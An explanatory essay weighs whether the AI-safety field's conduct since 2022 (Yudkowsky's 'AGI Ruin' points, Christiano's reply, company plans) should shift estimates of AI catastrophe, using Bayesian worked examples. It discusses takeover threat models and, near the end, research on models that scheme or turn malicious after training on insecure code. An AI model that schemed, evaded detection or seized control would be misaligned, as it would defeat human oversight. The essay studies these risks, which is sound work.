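# Whether the conduct of AI safety since 2022 should change estimates of AI catastrophe

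## The 2022 argument that the field's conduct shows poor odds of survival

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The field's most serious worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An AGI with the wrong goals might permanently take control of the future from humanity. People often express this worry as p(doom), their probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They differ on which catastrophes count and over how many years, so two people who give the same figure may hold quite different views.

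Most arguments about p(doom) concern the AI systems themselves, such as how quickly they will improve and whether training can give them safe goals. People's conduct may also be evidence of how humanity will cope, including which problems researchers pick or avoid, whether companies keep their promises, and whether governments act or wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an influential and very pessimistic interpretation of this conduct in June 2022, in the last part of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.

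The list has 43 numbered points. In the first 36, Yudkowsky argues on technical and strategic grounds that AI will surpass human ability, that a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that developers must therefore get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be alive to try again if they failed. In points 37 to 43, he turns to the human response to these difficulties. He answers an imagined objector who accepts the difficulties but points out that a whole field is working on them and that major organisations express grave concern.

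In the preamble, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve it. He sees the obstacle as humanity having little time and only one try, so how people use that time is part of his argument from the start.

### Points 37 to 43

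Point 37 is about untested optimism. Yudkowsky describes a cycle in which a young scientist or entrepreneur takes on a hard problem with high hopes, ignores the warnings of older colleagues, fails, and ends up a cautious veteran. His example of a field too new to have veterans is the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, whose proposers thought that a selected group could make a significant advance in one summer. This cycle usually does little damage, but he argues that with AGI the first serious failure kills the people who would have learned from it, so researchers should adopt now the pessimism they would otherwise learn from experience. He complains that nearly everyone else feels free to stay hopeful until they turn out to be wrong.

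*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects comments on the list from eight members of the team, without individual attribution. One of them mostly disagreed with point 37 because humanity seems risk-averse in general, and cited the FDA, the American drug regulator, as an example. The example only partly answers the point, because a drug regulator can learn from a medicine that harms some patients, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind a technology whose first serious failure leaves no one alive to learn from it.

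In point 38, Yudkowsky writes that almost all AI safety researchers work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper that claims success. He says the field also lacks a "recognition function", a way of telling real progress from the appearance of it. He argues that money would not help, because a billion dollars "would produce mostly noise" and drown out what little progress others were making. Growth in staff, papers or budgets therefore does not count against point 38, since Yudkowsky expected growth without progress. Two of the DeepMind respondents said that they could not evaluate the charge, because the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the field.

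In points 39 and 40, Yudkowsky considers who could do better. He says that he noticed the dangers without anyone arguing him into it, does not know how to teach this ability, and has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for someone to persuade them. He also does not think funders could simply hire celebrated scientists at $5 million apiece, because these scientists earned their fame in fields where results quickly show who is right and may do worse in fields where results do not. He concedes that gifted people in their twenties who have done the reading are more likely to contribute than strangers, but he would have somewhat more hope in credibly promising large payments for good work once someone has produced it.

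Of the seven points, the DeepMind team disagreed most with 39 and 42. One respondent found it "wild to imagine" that only people who had derived all the arguments themselves could make progress, and thought that every existing research field contradicts the idea. On point 40, another asked what anyone had tried. The question is fair, because point 40 is a forecast about an experiment that, as far as the respondent knew, no funder had run.

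In point 41, Yudkowsky notes that he was still the person writing the list twenty-one years after he took up the problem, even though he had tried hard to find a replacement before his health declined. He infers that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that", and adds that surviving worlds do not look like this. He uses "surviving world" to mean a possible world in which humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, and he judges the actual world by that standard. He does allow that others may have had the knowledge but lacked the ability to write it up.

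Point 42 turns from researchers to organisations. Yudkowsky writes that a surviving world would have had a written plan for survival, and not a secret one, several decades before 2022. In the actual world, he says, he immediately finds obvious holes in every candidate plan, and most organisations have no plan. He adds that few even realise they should "produce a pretend plan" to look better.

In point 43, Yudkowsky extends the comparison to humanity as a whole. In surviving worlds, he writes, key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. Work on the lethal problems began earlier, and half of the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Many people there raise dangers that might appear later, and they get either a plan for a solution or a reason why the danger should not arise. Yudkowsky says the response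 he gets is a shrug and a remark that everyone will have to wait for experimental evidence.

The DeepMind comments on point 43 need careful reading because the respondents worked partly from one-line summaries, and the summary of this point was only that too few people have noticed or understood the risks. One respondent mostly agreed with that. Another disagreed and remarked that anyone with a lower p(doom) basically has to disagree, since the point contains no argument to answer. This is a real weakness, because nobody has observed a surviving world, and any description of one therefore depends on a prior view of how hard the problem is. A person who thinks alignment is moderately difficult will imagine worlds that survive despite late starts and half-finished plans, and will find the actual world much less alarming by comparison.

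### Conduct as cause and conduct as symptom

These points combine three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The first is causal, in that the conduct itself lowers the chance of success. If researchers spend their years on publishable problems, the lethal ones stay unsolved, and a company without a plan will reach the critical try unprepared. Point 38 is mostly this claim, as is much of point 42.

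Yudkowsky also treats conduct as a symptom of a civilisation that cannot cope, most clearly in point 41. The lack of a second author did little direct harm, since the list now exists, but it matters to him because it suggests that almost nobody else can see the difficulties unaided. If MIRI had paid ten people to write similar lists, the symptom would have gone, but humanity would have been no more capable than before. Likewise, a company can remove the symptom by publishing a pretend plan, as in point 42, and still have no idea how to survive.

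The remaining claim is that bad conduct adds to a technical case that already implies doom. This risks counting the same fact twice. Yudkowsky says in point 38 that the field's real problems are "in fact out of reach". If so, even capable and honest researchers would drift towards problems they could solve, so the drift would be weak evidence about their character. Conduct also can't much change the estimate of someone who is already nearly certain of doom on technical grounds. It matters more to people who find the technical case unproven, including some at the centre of the field. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a large effort against it.

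At the end of the list, Yudkowsky writes that many of the worlds where people behave better "will die anyways", because the problem is hard to solve on a first try. If people have begun to behave well, anyone who shares his view of the difficulty should therefore raise their estimate of survival by less than the improvement in behaviour might suggest.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher and the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied on 19 June 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them about the technology. He conceded a good deal about the field's conduct. His fourth agreement, a milder version of point 38, is that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, that people gravitate to the most tractable research, and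 that relatively few researchers focus effectively on the technical problems most relevant to extinction. His eighteenth is that no current plan for alignment has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration, and that a clearer plan in advance would be better if the problem turns out to be severe and arrives quickly.

Christiano was not much more hopeful about society. He thought there was a good chance that the world would respond to the risk in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed that it was real. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge of this size at about even, and he had become less confident after seeing how it handled COVID.

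Christiano rejected the inference from missing plans and missing authors to poor odds of survival. His disagreement 26 is that surviving worlds do not have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky wants. He saw no sign that Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice, and no reason to defer to him about it. That August, the DeepMind team responded similarly to point 42, saying that the sort of plan they took Yudkowsky to mean did not seem necessary for survival.

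On point 41 (disagreement 27), Christiano thought the list served mainly as rhetoric or teaching, so other researchers' failure to write it showed what they had chosen to work on but little about their ability. He added that more careful arguments about more important difficulties already existed, citing ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of them overlap. ARC is Christiano's own organisation, but readers can compare the two documents. If his comparison holds, the claim that only one person could produce such a list is false.

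In the comments on Christiano's post, one researcher wrote that he had privately drawn up his own disagreements when the list came out, and that others had probably not written such a list because they did not consider it a priority. Yudkowsky replied "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had feared how others would react to their disagreement until Christiano went first. The researcher's account weakens point 41 by offering a reason for silence other than inability. If Yudkowsky's suspicion is right, though, the field has a different fault, because people who keep their criticism to themselves cannot correct one another's errors.

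Christiano also questioned whether Yudkowsky is a good judge of research. He argued that society had spent very little total effort on alignment and that MIRI's own failures were weak evidence about what a mature field could do. He also said Yudkowsky had wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the existence of the Higgs boson, and real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Yudkowsky's forecasting record matters because points 38 to 42 depend heavily on his ability to tell good research from bad. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (April 2026) judged Christiano a better forecaster of AI progress than Yudkowsky, but not by a huge margin.

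Christiano's first disagreement may matter most for how much weight to give conduct. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments before it. He also thought that nothing will force developers to solve alignment before they build AGI, and that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but changes the scientific problem much less. If he is right, conduct matters more as a cause than it does on Yudkowsky's view, because where the science is feasible, survival depends a great deal on whether institutions do the work.

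### The question of what the plan is

A reader in the comments on the post responded to disagreement 26 by asking Christiano what the plan was, if he believed there was one. The reader added that a written, public plan would be noticeably comforting.

Christiano did not produce a plan. He answered that most worlds lack a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, whether they survive or not, and that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing will not closely follow any existing plan. He also said that humanity had no plan that would stand up to scrutiny and work with an acceptably high probability. He said many people hoped to hold back powerful AGI until the known holes were closed, and some had thought about how to get a delay of six months to two years if the signs looked bad, but he would not call that a plan. He agreed that the best worlds have many good plans and extensive analysis of them, and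 said he would give the best possible world a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle.

If most surviving worlds and most doomed worlds lack a plan, the lack of one is weak evidence about which kind we live in. On Christiano's account it is still a bad sign, because it rules out the best worlds, where the odds of survival were highest. He and Yudkowsky agree that there is no plan and that this should lower estimates of survival, but they disagree about how much.

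Another commenter cited the Wright brothers as a counterexample, since they learned to fly without anything that Yudkowsky would count as a plan. The reply was that Yudkowsky has no general faith in plans. He wants one here because he believes that trial and error, which worked for the Wrights, will fail when the first serious AI accident kills everyone. Point 42 therefore depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems, a technical question that evidence about organisations cannot settle.

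Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky but shares many of his concerns, reviewed the exchange in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023). She took Christiano to believe that a plan exists, which is rather more than he claimed in the thread. The plan was "prosaic" alignment, the attempt to make systems safe with techniques close to those now in use. Most of her criticism was technical, but she also objected that his post did not plainly state that civilisation is "nowhere near to a reasonably cautious trajectory", whichever plan is the most promising. She compared the situation to a company proposing a controlled supernova near the solar system based on a theory nobody understands. Her complaint about recklessness would stand even if Yudkowsky were wrong about plans.

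Another commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* was still making the complaint about plans, saying that few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws. The commenter also described the AI company Anthropic's approach, in a critic's terms rather than the company's own, as applying every available method and hoping that the sum is good enough.

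### What would have counted against the argument

A reader who reviewed *AGI Ruin* on the web forum LessWrong praises points 37 to 43 for predicting trends that later continued. However, a prediction is hard to credit unless it was clear beforehand what would have refuted it. Reversing each complaint gives a rough list of the observations that should have counted against Yudkowsky's argument, and shows whose conduct each would involve.

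| Point | Whose conduct | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Scientists and entrepreneurs building AI | Developers give up something valuable because of a predicted danger, before any failure forces them to |
| 38 | Alignment researchers | Researchers solve a problem that pessimists had named in advance as central, and pessimists accept the result |
| 39 and 40 | Researchers, recruits and funders | People whom others had to persuade, or whom funders hired from other fields, produce such results |
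| 41 | Researchers | Several people independently publish comparable analyses of the lethal difficulties |
| 42 | Organisations | An organisation publishes a plan that survives hostile criticism, and follows it when doing so is costly |
| 43 | Humanity at large | Leading scientists move into alignment in large numbers and make progress, and people in charge look for flaws in their own plans |

The entry for point 41 had a candidate in 2022, the ARC report. The other entries mostly concerned future events, and they call for different kinds of evidence. A new law or a shift in public opinion bears on point 43, and on point 42 if it makes companies write and keep better plans. It doesn't affect point 38, because a government can found an institute or approve a budget without anyone learning to tell real progress from apparent progress. A breakthrough in alignment research would be strong evidence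 against point 38 but would show little about whether companies would use it.

Yudkowsky's surviving-world standard requires, among other things, that the plan exist decades before 2022 and that serious work begin earlier than it did. Nothing people have done since 2022 can meet those two conditions.

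## How an observation about conduct should change an estimate

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that nobody had a plan and disagreed about how far this should lower an estimate of survival. Probability theory has a standard tool for such questions, Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

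new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation multiplies the odds of survival by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if humanity survives divided by its probability if humanity does not. Suppose a company delays a profitable product over a safety concern, and this would happen in 60% of the futures in which humanity survives and 30% of those in which it doesn't. The ratio is 2, so the odds of survival double. For someone with a p(doom) of 90%, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which gives a p(doom) of 9/11, or about 82%.

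| p(doom) before | After an observation twice as likely if humanity survives | After one ten times as likely | After one half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.95% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 95% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 18% |

How informative an event is depends only on the ratio of its chances in surviving and doomed futures. An event with a 6% chance in surviving futures and a 3% chance in doomed ones is as informative, when it happens, as the delayed product. It doesn't matter whether the event is welcome. If companies publish statements about safety in 95% of surviving futures and 90% of doomed ones, the ratio is only 1.06, which lowers a p(doom) of 50% to just under 49%. An alarming but minor accident could lower it more, if such accidents frighten developers into taking care and are therefore more common in futures that end well.

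An act usually has a high ratio when it would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. A careless company can easily express concern about extinction, but it will rarely give up a year of revenue.

### The logistic success curve

In the table, the same observation moves a p(doom) of 50% by 17 points and a p(doom) of 99.9% by a tenth of a point. This is because probability plotted against the logarithm of the odds forms an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve when the outcome is a project's success. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always produces the same shift along the horizontal axis, but the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. It is about 250 times as steep at a survival chance of 50% as at 0.1%.

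Yudkowsky had already put numbers on the idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from 2017. In it, a security expert called Coral puts the odds against a company's drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might make success five times as likely, she says, but odds of 200,000 to 1 still round to a 0.0% chance. She would gladly look for improvements to a project with a 15% chance, because a good one might raise it to 30% or even 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take such a project from 15% to about 47%.

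Coral bases her estimate of a million to one almost entirely on conduct. Mr. Topaz, the head of the company, plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber raises the danger of fraud, he replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money away. Coral thinks people who can build secure systems worry about such failures unprompted, so a competent leader would almost never talk like this, and she therefore takes the likelihood ratio to be tiny. Hearing that Topaz told his investors how concerned he was about drone safety doesn't change her estimate, because an incompetent leader would say that too. Her reasoning is valid if she is right about how competent leaders behave, but the dialogue contains little evidence for that beyond her own assertion.

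In April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity. He thought the chance of survival was so low that it would still round to 0% if doubled, and he suggested that people measure their contributions in the logarithm of the odds, which he called dignity. Each doubling of the odds then counts as one bit, however low the odds are to begin with. He said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where the curve is steep, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

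He was writing about efforts to change the outcome, but the same arithmetic applies to observations. If someone with a p(doom) of 99.9% accepts that a piece of good conduct is twice as likely in a surviving world, taking that evidence into account will hardly change their figure. But ten such independent observations would multiply the odds of survival by 1,024 and bring p(doom) down to about 49%.

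### How the difficulty of alignment limits the evidence

Good conduct can save humanity only if there is something it can accomplish. If alignment is easy, even careless developers will probably manage it, and if it is hard enough, careful ones will fail too. Some made-up survival chances make this concrete:

| Difficulty of alignment | Chance of survival with good conduct | Chance of survival with poor conduct |
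|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% |
| Middling | 60% | 20% |
| Hard | 5% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row describes the actual world, so a person has to weight the rows by how likely each seems. Someone who gives them equal weight has a p(doom) of 47% if conduct is good (100% minus the average of 95%, 60% and 5%) and 65% if it is poor. Other weights give other gaps:

| Weight on easy, middling and hard | p(doom) with good conduct | p(doom) with poor conduct | Gap |
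|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 41% | 78% | 37 points |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 11% | 22% | 11 points |

Conduct matters most to the estimate of someone who is fairly sure that alignment is of middling difficulty, because in that case the outcome depends on how well people behave. It matters least, in percentage points, to someone like Yudkowsky who is fairly sure that alignment is hard. This is partly because the same change in odds moves a probability less when the probability is near zero. Good conduct gives about twice the odds of survival that poor conduct gives, both with equal weights on each difficulty and with 90% on hard, but the gap is 18 percentage points with equal weights and 6 with 90% on hard. With 90% on middling, good conduct gives five times the odds.

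Observing conduct also changes an estimate by less than the full gap. Before looking, someone who gives the rows equal weight and thinks good and poor conduct equally likely has a p(doom) of about 56%. Finding out whether conduct was good or poor moves that estimate 9 points down or up, which is half the gap.

All these figures assume that conduct and difficulty are independent, but there are reasons to expect a correlation in either direction. A hard problem may cause poor conduct, for example by pushing researchers towards easier questions that they can publish on. Suppose conduct is good in 70% of the worlds where alignment is easy, 50% where it is middling and 30% where it is hard. Poor conduct is then also a sign that alignment is hard. If the three difficulties are equally likely at the start, p(doom) becomes 35% after observing good conduct and 76% after observing poor conduct, a gap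 of 41 percentage points instead of 18.

But difficulty may also cause good conduct. Developers whose systems keep misbehaving have more reason to slow down than developers whose systems give no trouble. If we swap the 70% and the 30%, so that conduct is best where alignment is hardest, p(doom) is 59% after good conduct and 53% after poor conduct. Good conduct still improves the chance of survival at every level of difficulty, so it is still worth promoting. But observing it slightly raises p(doom), because people seldom take such trouble unless something has alarmed them. Whether good conduct should raise or lower the estimate therefore depends on why people are behaving well, and a report that a company has paused its work is hard to interpret without knowing the reason for the pause.

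In April 2022, Yudkowsky gave another reason why good conduct might achieve little. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On that view, the survival chances in the table depend on the least careful company able to build a dangerous system, so evidence about the most careful company should change an estimate less.

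### Conduct that people already expected

Probability theory also limits how a person may react to evidence that has not arrived yet. Yudkowsky named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has happened. The estimate a person holds today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. In the delayed product example, someone who starts with a p(doom) of 50% should give the delay a 45% probability, the average of 60% and 30%. The delay would lower their p(doom) to 33%. If the company ships on time, their p(doom) must rise to about 64%, so that the weighted average of the two results is 50%.

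Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women and described the witch trials in 1631. The courts treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one argument from each pair and might have found it persuasive.

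People can make the same mistake about AI companies. A pessimist may treat the lack of a safety plan as a sign of catastrophe, then dismiss a published plan as public relations. An optimist may take calm at the companies as proof that there is no danger, and alarm as proof that responsible people are in charge. Bad conduct should raise someone's estimate only if good conduct would have lowered it. The pessimist can consistently treat a published plan as weak evidence of safety and its absence as strong evidence of danger, but only if they had expected companies to publish one.

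The principle also applies to the size of each change. Suppose someone has a p(doom) of 80% and is 90% sure that a company will break a promise. If a broken promise would raise their p(doom) to 82%, a kept promise must lower it to 62%. Behaviour that they were certain of should not change their estimate at all. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he expected bad conduct, so more of it should barely change his estimate. He is also among the people whose estimates should change most in response to good conduct, at least when the change is measured in odds.

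Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the principle to AI in a May 2023 essay. It implies, he wrote, that people should see at most a 1 in 10 chance that their probability for something will later rise tenfold, and at most a 1 in 2 chance that it will double. He had in mind sceptics who say they will worry once experts do. Someone at 1% who would go to 10% on seeing widespread expert concern, and who thinks such concern more likely than not, should already be above 5%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone with a p(doom) of 99.9% gives survival a probability of 0.1%, so they should see at most a 1 in 500 chance of ever coming down to 50%.

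Carlsmith recalled hearing someone who was worried about AI say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. He objected that if experiments and events can make a person more worried when they turn out badly, they must also be somewhat reassuring when they don't.

People can predict which way their estimate will probably move without breaking the rule, though it is often misread as forbidding this. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will tell them. They can predict with 80% confidence that the sign will not appear and their estimate will rise to 10%. The rule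 still holds because there is a 20% chance that the estimate will drop to zero, which keeps the average at 8%. Likewise, someone who expects powerful AI soon, and expects to survive it, can become more worried for some years without making an error, though only by a limited amount.

Yudkowsky has described learning about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. The post *Understanding Eliezer's “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* (March 2022) works through the algebra and concludes that such a person should change their estimate in that direction before learning any of the facts. One commenter gives the example of project planning, where people forecast as if everything will go smoothly, although they would admit, if asked, that some setback is likely. By the same reasoning, someone who expects to find holes in every company's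 safety policy should lower their estimate of the chance of survival before reading any of the policies, and should not lower it again for each hole they find.

How often an estimate should move depends on whether the evidence arrives in small or large pieces. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, or four to five a week if the answer becomes clear over ten years. The average number of steps falls with the square of their size, so ten-point steps would take only 25. One reader, whose p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks, calculated that about ten such moves a year would be right and concluded that they were updating too much.

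Another participant, Lawrence, pointed out that the result depends on evidence arriving steadily. If people learn nothing until either a catastrophe happens or ten years pass, a p(doom) of 50% falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. He and Kwa agreed that nobody should aim for a given number of updates or fixate on individual news articles. Even so, the calculation is a useful check on anyone who shifts their estimate by ten points whenever a company changes a policy.

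A long, slow rise in someone's estimate may look suspicious, as if they should have seen where it was heading. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* defends such people against the advice to jump straight to the end of the trend. If each small piece of evidence could have gone the other way, a run of bad news can raise an estimate steadily without any mistake in the person's reasoning.

### Observations with a common cause

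Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent of one another given the outcome. Observations of conduct rarely are, because companies watch one another, hire from the same pool of people and answer to the same investors and governments.

Suppose six companies publish safety policies, and each policy on its own is 1.5 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. If the six decisions were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11, and a p(doom) of 90% would fall to 44%. But if one government asked all six for a policy and none wanted to refuse, the six policies amount to one observation, that the government asked and companies comply with such requests. The ratio is then nearer 1.5, and p(doom) falls only to 86%.

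Several pieces of bad news can have the same cause. A company under pressure from a rival may shorten its tests, weaken a promise and lose the staff who objected, all within a few months. Someone who counts these as three separate signs of danger has counted the pressure three times. The correct procedure is to ask how much more likely each new event is in a world that survives than in one that doesn't, given everything already known. Once the pressure and the shortened tests are known, the departure of a few unhappy employees may be about equally likely in both, so it would barely change the estimate. Their departure would be stronger evidence if they left over something new.

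How much a piece of news should change an estimate also depends on how it reached the reader. If a careful company's model passes 90% of safety tests and a careless company's passes 50%, a pass on one test chosen by an outsider is 1.8 times as likely for the careful company. But if each company runs five tests and publishes only one that its model passed, almost every careful company will have a pass to publish, and so will 97% of careless ones. A published pass is then only about 1.03 times as likely for a careful company.

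Critics and journalists also select which events to report. A resignation in protest makes the news more readily than a thousand employees staying in their jobs, and the public may never learn that a company abandoned a dangerous product. A reader applying Bayes' rule should therefore update on having come across a report of the event, which can have a very different likelihood ratio from the event itself. Evidence is more useful when somebody decided in advance what to look at, for instance by listing every promise a company made and checking each one.

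### The objection that p(doom) has no method behind it

All of this assumes a starting figure, and critics of p(doom) object that nobody has a validated way of producing one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a record of impacts and a physical theory of orbits. There is no such record or theory for extinction by AI, and the industrial revolution and the extinctions of other animals are poor guides to whether people can control machines cleverer than themselves. That leaves personal judgement, which the critics think looks more scientific than it is once somebody attaches a percentage to it. They don't object to forecasting in general, but they worry that governments may impose costly rules because of a number that no official could justify to the people who bear the cost.

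The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, improved other kinds of prediction by making forecasters commit to a measurable outcome and a deadline, then checking who was right. Harford notes that this method is not much help when the outcome is everyone's death.

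He describes a partial remedy, a project involving Tetlock that uses AI systems to forecast smaller AI disasters as well, starting at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. That depends on whether extinction would resemble a larger ordinary accident, and Yudkowsky, among others, denies that it would.

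Harford also observes that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation. Stating a p(doom) is therefore a form of conduct too. A researcher who announces a higher figure than last year's may have changed their mind or may be addressing a different audience.

The objection is strongest against the starting figure. The likelihood ratio is easier to argue about because it doesn't depend on that figure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9% and someone who puts it at 10% can agree that a company is about twice as likely to give up a large contract over a safety concern in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. They can then agree that both should roughly double their odds of survival. They can also give reasons for the ratio, such as what the company stood to lose and whether a careless rival would have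 done the same.

This reply has limits, because the ratio also rests on judgement. Nobody has observed a set of surviving worlds in which to count how often companies keep their promises. The ratio also depends partly on a person's other beliefs. In the example of the three difficulties, good conduct changed the odds by a factor of two for one person and five for another, purely because they disagreed about alignment. People can reasonably hope to settle whether a ratio is above or below 1 and whether it is nearer to 1.1, 2 or 10. That is enough to show that some widely discussed events should hardly affect an estimate and that a few others should matter.

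A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an unusually candid example of the method going wrong. In 2025 he estimated p(doom) by multiplying his probabilities for the steps in an argument for catastrophe, and got about 37.5%. This seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier prophecies of humanity's end had all failed; 0.2 because superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, put the risk very low; and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were carrying on as if there were no great danger. His final figure was 3.38%.

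Part of the error was that he multiplied a probability by the Bayes factors, which should multiply odds. Applied to the odds, his factors would have given about 5.1%. He also treated the three factors as independent, although superforecasters presumably know about the failed prophecies and can see what the developers are doing. A commenter noticed that the factors largely determined the answer and suspected that the author might have chosen different ones if the first calculation had come out differently.

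The author based the factor of 0.6 on conduct. He had reasoned that developers and officials are not suicidal, would stop if they believed AI would kill them and their children, and know more than he does. In 2026 he called this politically naive. He now thought developers might believe in the danger and continue anyway, because they consider the benefits worth the risk, because their rivals would not stop, or even because some of them would accept human extinction. Officials might keep quiet to protect their careers. If developers would almost certainly continue whether or not AI is dangerous, their continuing has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the factor should have been close to 1 too. Readers can assess this argument without a starting p(doom).

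He also dropped the factor for failed prophecies, partly because people can only look back on a history without an extinction in it. He kept the superforecasters, but instead of applying a factor for them, he averaged their estimate with his own, giving theirs a weight of 60%, which he admitted was largely arbitrary. His new p(doom) was 17.42%. His estimate before any adjustment had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and applying the old factors to the new estimate would have given 3.8%. Nearly all of the fivefold increase came from the change of method, so a reader who saw only the two headline figures would have learned very little about what had happened in the world in the meantime.

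## Interpretability and alignment research since 2022

If Yudkowsky was right in point 38 that alignment researchers cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, their own reports of success are nearly worthless as evidence. The most useful evidence therefore comes from results that outsiders can check and results judged by standards set in advance.

In a 2024 online discussion, someone asked people with a p(doom) above 50% which experimental achievements on current or near-future models would bring it below 25%. One person wanted a mathematical theory that predicts how far an AI agent's behaviour will fall short of the best possible, and that holds up in varied tests. Another wanted AI systems whose written reasoning people could trust because tests had shown that the systems could not scheme without getting caught. Developers would also have to be able to scale these systems up to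 AGI without losing this property. Participants also discussed an inspection method that would always find the worst a model might do, even if the model tried to hide it. These standards are demanding, and the person who asked for trustworthy reasoning still expected politics to change their estimate more than any technical result.

### Growth in people and money

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and that people making AI more capable outnumbered them roughly 300 to 1. OpenAI's team for aligning systems smarter than humans had about seven members. He thought hardly anyone was working on the core difficulties. In his view, many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest were studying loosely related questions or techniques that would predictably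 fail for superhuman systems.

A later count by Stephen McAleese, limited to people whose employers list them as full-time safety researchers, implies growth of roughly 20% a year. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's figure of 300 would have grown to about 520 by 2026, though the two may have counted different people. Interest has grown faster than employment. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, had 460 applicants for summer 2023 and more than 1,220 a year later. Roger Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009 and reviewed its progress in early 2026, says the field is short of funding, not candidates or mentors.

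These figures show that more people want to work on the problem, which is some evidence about public attention. But point 38 already allowed for growth without progress, so rebutting it requires evidence from the research itself.

### What interpretability can now do

Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, is the best candidate for real progress. In 2022, by Dearnaley's account, researchers could explain only trivial parts of small models, such as how they match up brackets. By 2025, if a model reliably did something strange, a good team could usually explain why within weeks or months and find a way to detect and stop the behaviour. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. By June, several teams had traced the change to an internal pattern that corresponds to a malicious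 character, and had shown how to reverse the change.

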